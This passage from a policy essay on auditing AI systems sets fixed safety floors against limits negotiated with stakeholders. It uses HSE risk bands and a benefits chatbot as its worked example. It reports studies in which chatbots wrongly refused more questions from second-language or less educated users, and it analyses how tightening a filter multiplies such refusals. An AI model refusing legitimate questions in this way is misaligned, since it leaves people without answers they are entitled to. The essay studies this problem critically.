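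The top band works much like a safety floor, but the middle band is a weaker precedent for negotiated criteria. In the middle band, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but it doesn't need the agreement of the people exposed. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators could in theory apply other tests there, including the consent of those affected. The bands also measure only the risk of harm, while stakeholders in an AI audit may negotiate about fairness, explanations or privacy.

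The boundaries themselves are partly negotiated. HSE attributes them to "much deliberation and negotiation" that reflects stakeholders' values, and calls its figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks. It also admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. If an AI regulator set its floor this loosely, most cases would depend on the negotiated criteria.

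### When stakeholders want a stricter or a looser limit

Suppose a welfare agency wants to deploy a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. The safety floor allows at most 1 in 10,000 answers to be dangerous, such as one that tells a diabetic to skip insulin until a payment arrives.

Claimants might ask for a stricter limit of 1 in 20,000. The floor allows this because it sets only the least protection that anyone may accept. But if the stricter limit is one of five negotiated criteria and the chatbot needs to meet only four, the agency could exceed it and still deploy the chatbot. To prevent this, claimants would have to make the limit compulsory. They should also consider that an auditor would need about twice as many tests to check it, and that a more cautious chatbot might refuse more legitimate questions.

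Britain recently had a similar argument about asbestos. After the EU lowered its exposure limit, HSE reviewed whether to lower Britain's limit of 0.1 fibres per millilitre of air. Gordons LLP's *HSE publishes asbestos control limit review* (2026) reports that HSE found no clear evidence that a lower limit would reduce exposure or improve health, and that lower levels were difficult to measure. But HSE (2025) had stressed that being below the limit does not make an exposure acceptable, and employers must still keep exposure as low as reasonably practicable. The welfare agency likewise couldn't refuse to discuss a stricter limit just because its chatbot had met the safety floor.

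Claimants who are tired of refusals might instead want a looser limit, such as 3 dangerous answers in 10,000. The rule forbids this because some of the people harmed would not have agreed to it. Claimants could ask whoever sets the floor to change it for future audits, but meanwhile the chatbot would have to meet the existing limit.

Consent can still affect where the floor lies. HSE's upper limit on risk is ten times higher for workers than for members of the public, on whom others impose a risk "in the wider interest of society". An AI regulator could similarly allow a higher risk for informed volunteers in a trial. Claimants with no other practical way to get an answer are more like the public than like volunteers.

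Kazeev and Phan defend the floor even where most people would lower it. They cite a survey in which 54% of people in Lebanon had used personal connections to get public services, and they argue that AI should not help people obtain jobs or services through favouritism, because doing so would strengthen the system that makes favours necessary. They are more flexible about honesty. An assistant that lectured users who asked for a sales pitch would lose them to a competitor, so they accept a standard somewhat above society's own, which developers can tighten later, though they still forbid the model to assert anything it represents as false. They therefore let commercial pressure, but not the preferences of the people affected, influence how strictly the floor is enforced.

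### When a safety measure causes another harm

The hardest conflict arises when the agency can meet the safety floor only by breaking a promise to stakeholders. In testing, the chatbot gives dangerous advice too often, so the agency tries a stronger filter.

| | Original filter | Stronger filter | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice per 10,000 answers | 3 | 1 | 1 (fixed) |
| Wrongful refusals for second-language users | 2% | 9% | 5% (negotiated) |

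Neither version meets both limits. If people ask 100,000 legitimate questions a month, 20,000 of them from second-language users, the stronger filter prevents 20 dangerous answers but wrongly refuses 1,400 more of the second-language users' questions, or 70 for each dangerous answer prevented. Some refusals could also be dangerous, for example if a claimant misses a deadline and loses the money for rent. The safety metric covers only what the chatbot tells people, so it would not include this harm.

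Real chatbots have treated users unequally in this way. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) added short invented user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, refused almost 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase. The biographies varied education as well as language, so language alone may not explain the gap.

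The gap can also be reversed. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that models refused less often when users wrote in dialect, but were also worse at flagging sensitive topics. These studies show that an agency would need to measure refusals separately for each group, but they don't show that tightening a filter causes unequal refusals, because none of them compared a weaker filter with a stronger one.

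The evaluation should also measure dangerous advice by group. If second-language users ask a fifth of the questions and receive 3 dangerous answers per 10,000, while everyone else receives 0.5, the average is 1 per 10,000 and the chatbot meets the floor. That average would not show that second-language users are less protected. The upper limits in HSE's framework rest on the idea that every individual has a right to a certain level of protection, which an overall average can't guarantee.

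The agency has four ways out:

| Way out | Dangerous advice | Effect on second-language users |
|---|---|---|
| Floor first: deploy the stronger filter | Meets the limit | 9% of their questions get wrongful refusals |
| Redesign the chatbot or the service around it | Must meet the limit | Refusals must fall to 5% or less |
| Don't deploy | None from the chatbot | They keep the existing service, with whatever faults it has |
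| Renegotiate the ceiling | Meets the limit | They accept more refusals, perhaps in return for something else |

The rule permits putting the floor first only if k, the number of negotiated criteria the chatbot must meet, is low enough. If the chatbot meets the other four criteria, the agency may deploy it with 9% wrongful refusals when k is four, but not when k is five. A rule that looks neutral could therefore leave second-language users bearing the whole burden of keeping everyone safe.

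Redesign is the best option if it works. The agency might find that the filter mistakes unusual phrasing for a dangerous request, and let the chatbot ask what the user means before refusing. It could also pass refused questions to human advisers. If the advisers promptly answered 1,000 of the 1,800 questions that the stronger filter wrongly refuses for second-language users each month, 800 would remain, or 4%. But stakeholders would have to agree that a question answered by a person no longer counts as a refusal, or the agency would have met the ceiling by changing the metric.

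The agency can keep using its existing service while it works on this. As in Amsterdam, the existing service isn't automatically safer, so the agency should apply the same tests to its helpline staff.

If redesign fails, it is reasonable to renegotiate, but only the negotiated ceiling can change because the safety floor is fixed. The agency knows this, and if it expects claimants to give way, it has less reason to spend money on a better filter. Any higher ceiling should therefore require the consent of second-language users, since a majority made up of other claimants would lose nothing by approving it. In exchange, second-language users could ask for a staffed helpline and a return to the old ceiling after six months.

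HSE has long recognised conflicts of this kind. Banning one solvent may lead factories to use a more hazardous one, and better ventilation in a workshop may blow fumes into the neighbourhood. HSE compares the reduction in one risk with the increase in the other. An agency that looked only at dangerous advice would skip this comparison.

### When stakeholders reject a system that passes

Claimants might also reject a chatbot that has met every safety limit and all five negotiated criteria. The rule allows this because its "only if" makes passing necessary for deployment but doesn't oblige anyone to deploy.

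Their rejection may mean that the tests missed something. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that current safety benchmarks are an inadequate basis for declaring a system safe to deploy, and warns that they can neglect what matters most to affected communities. If claimants find that they can't understand the chatbot's correct answers, they have identified a sixth criterion, which is whether the answers are understandable. The agency should let the original pass stand and decide whether the new objection is serious enough to delay deployment until someone can test it.

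Regulators sometimes act on public concern even when a risk is statistically low. In 1993 four young people died while canoeing in Lyme Bay. The historic risk of death in such activities was low, and HSE notes that governments normally reserve licensing for much more dangerous work. But a public consultation supported licences for companies that run adventure activities for young people, and the rules came into force in 1996. People expected a very high standard of care from these companies, which an average death rate didn't measure.

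Other objections can't be turned into tests. A claimant may think that a person should answer anyone asking for help with rent, however accurate the chatbot is. The agency should settle whether to use a chatbot at all before it spends money on an audit, ideally through a vote of an elected body. If every claimant could veto the chatbot after it passed the audit, the negotiated criteria would have little purpose, and claimants who wanted to use the chatbot would lose out.

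### Why a small audit can't certify the floor

Community groups could check many of the negotiated criteria themselves, but they couldn't establish that dangerous answers are as rare as the floor requires. The arithmetic is the same as for finding a victim of a rare harm. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an auditor needs n independent trials without a failure, where

(1 − 1/10,000)^n ≤ 0.05

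n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

That is about 30,000 trials. If 20 claimants shared the work, each would have to ask 1,500 questions, which would take 50 hours at two minutes per question.

If the 20 claimants ask 50 questions each and see no dangerous answers in those 1,000 trials, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 30 in 10,000, which is 30 times the limit. With its original filter, the chatbot exceeds the limit, yet it would give no dangerous answers in 74% of such audits.

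Even the stronger filter would probably fail a proper test. If its true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has a 95% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer in 30,000 trials. A chatbot ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time. The auditor could allow up to three dangerous answers, but would then need about 77,500 trials for the same confidence. Developers therefore need to aim for a rate well below the limit, which is a practical reason for the safety margins Raman and colleagues recommend.

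Small audits are much better at checking the ceiling on refusals. If second-language users ask 300 legitimate questions, a 5% ceiling allows 15 wrongful refusals. The stronger filter would produce 27 on average and has about a 1% chance of producing 15 or fewer. A small audit can also show that a system breaks the floor. Two dangerous answers in 1,000 ordinary questions would be strong evidence, because a chatbot exactly at the limit would give two or more about 0.5% of the time.

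These figures assume that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask. *NLG Evaluation* (2026) points out that safety depends on worst cases and deliberate attacks, so a representative sample isn't enough and auditors will almost certainly need to monitor systems in use. An agency could pay a specialist laboratory to run the 30,000 trials automatically. Claimants could help define what counts as a dangerous answer and check a sample of the laboratory's judgments. If the laboratory's software missed one dangerous answer in five, the auditor would need about 37,000 trials rather than 30,000.

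### Who draws the line

The layered rule gives a lot of power to whoever decides what belongs in the floor. *Personalisation within bounds* concedes that restrictions set at the top bind everyone below, and leaves open which principles, apart from existing law, should determine those restrictions. Having a floor also doesn't guarantee much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that a company can score well for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model before deployment.

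Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of their floor is judged by something other than popularity. Accuracy is judged against reality, for instance, and competence by results. This is a fair defence of what to measure, but where to set the threshold is still a value judgment. They also doubt that stakeholders should negotiate the floor, because people with harmful values might use the process to endorse those values. But they want developers to publish each version of the floor and let affected communities challenge it.

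The two positions are compatible if the floor is fixed during an audit but can be revised elsewhere. In the system HSE described in 2001, a scientific committee reviewed the evidence on each hazardous substance and recommended an exposure limit if it could identify a safe level. Otherwise, a second committee weighed the health risks against the cost of reducing them. Employers and employees had representatives on both committees, and the public could comment before the limit took effect. Workers therefore had a say in the national limit, but no employer could persuade its own staff to accept a looser one.

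AI regulators could copy this arrangement. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) already recommends that developers consult the public and seek guidance from regulators when deciding how much risk to accept. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) proposes that whoever sets a boundary should state what it excludes and why, name who decided, record dissent where that is safe, and offer an appeal. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that researchers should report whether a safety rule suppresses some populations more than others. For the benefits chatbot, that would mean publishing the 9% refusal rate beside the safety result.

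### A floor that keeps growing

Even a well-run process could add so many limits to the safety floor that stakeholders have nothing left to negotiate. Raman and colleagues show how easily limits can accumulate. Their November 2024 draft covered dangerous capabilities that people might misuse. After a workshop and written feedback, the February 2025 version also covered discrimination, inequality, economic loss and "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". These additions had good reasons behind them, since large-scale discrimination can do severe harm. But if a regulator put every question of equal treatment into the floor, loan applicants could no longer choose between demographic parity and equal opportunity.

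Keeping the floor small requires a test for what goes into it. For Kazeev and Phan, a value is open to negotiation if no external benchmark shows one side to be right and both sides respect the floor. Their test would leave the choice of fairness metric open, but it depends on already knowing what the floor contains. HSE offers a more practical model because it sets numerical boundaries only for risks of death. An AI regulator could limit the floor to legally protected rights and severe harms that are irreversible or fall on people outside the negotiation. The regulator could still forbid discrimination in general and let stakeholders choose a fairness metric and a threshold at least as strict as the law requires.

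### Mixing paradigms

Guba and Lincoln would object that the compromise mixes paradigms, which they warn against, though they present this as a caveat rather than a demand for purity. They would not object to the use of numbers, since their method allows quantitative evidence. Under their method, stakeholders can negotiate a 5% ceiling on refusals and then count the refusals.

The fixed limit is harder to reconcile with Guba and Lincoln's method. They require everyone who takes part to promise to share power and reconsider their values, and a regulator defending a limit of 1 in 10,000 can't promise either. If every stakeholder agreed that 3 in 10,000 was fine, a constructivist evaluator would report their agreement, but under the layered rule the limit would still apply. An auditor who uses the rule therefore follows Guba and Lincoln's negotiation procedure but isn't carrying out a constructivist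 evaluation as they define it.

The auditor can at least disclose the fixed limits from the start. The contract that precedes a constructivist evaluation could list them, along with who set them and how to challenge them. The regulator would then have no reason to join the circles and pretend to be open to persuasion. Before committing their time, participants would know which questions they could decide, and those who thought too little was left to decide could refuse to take part.
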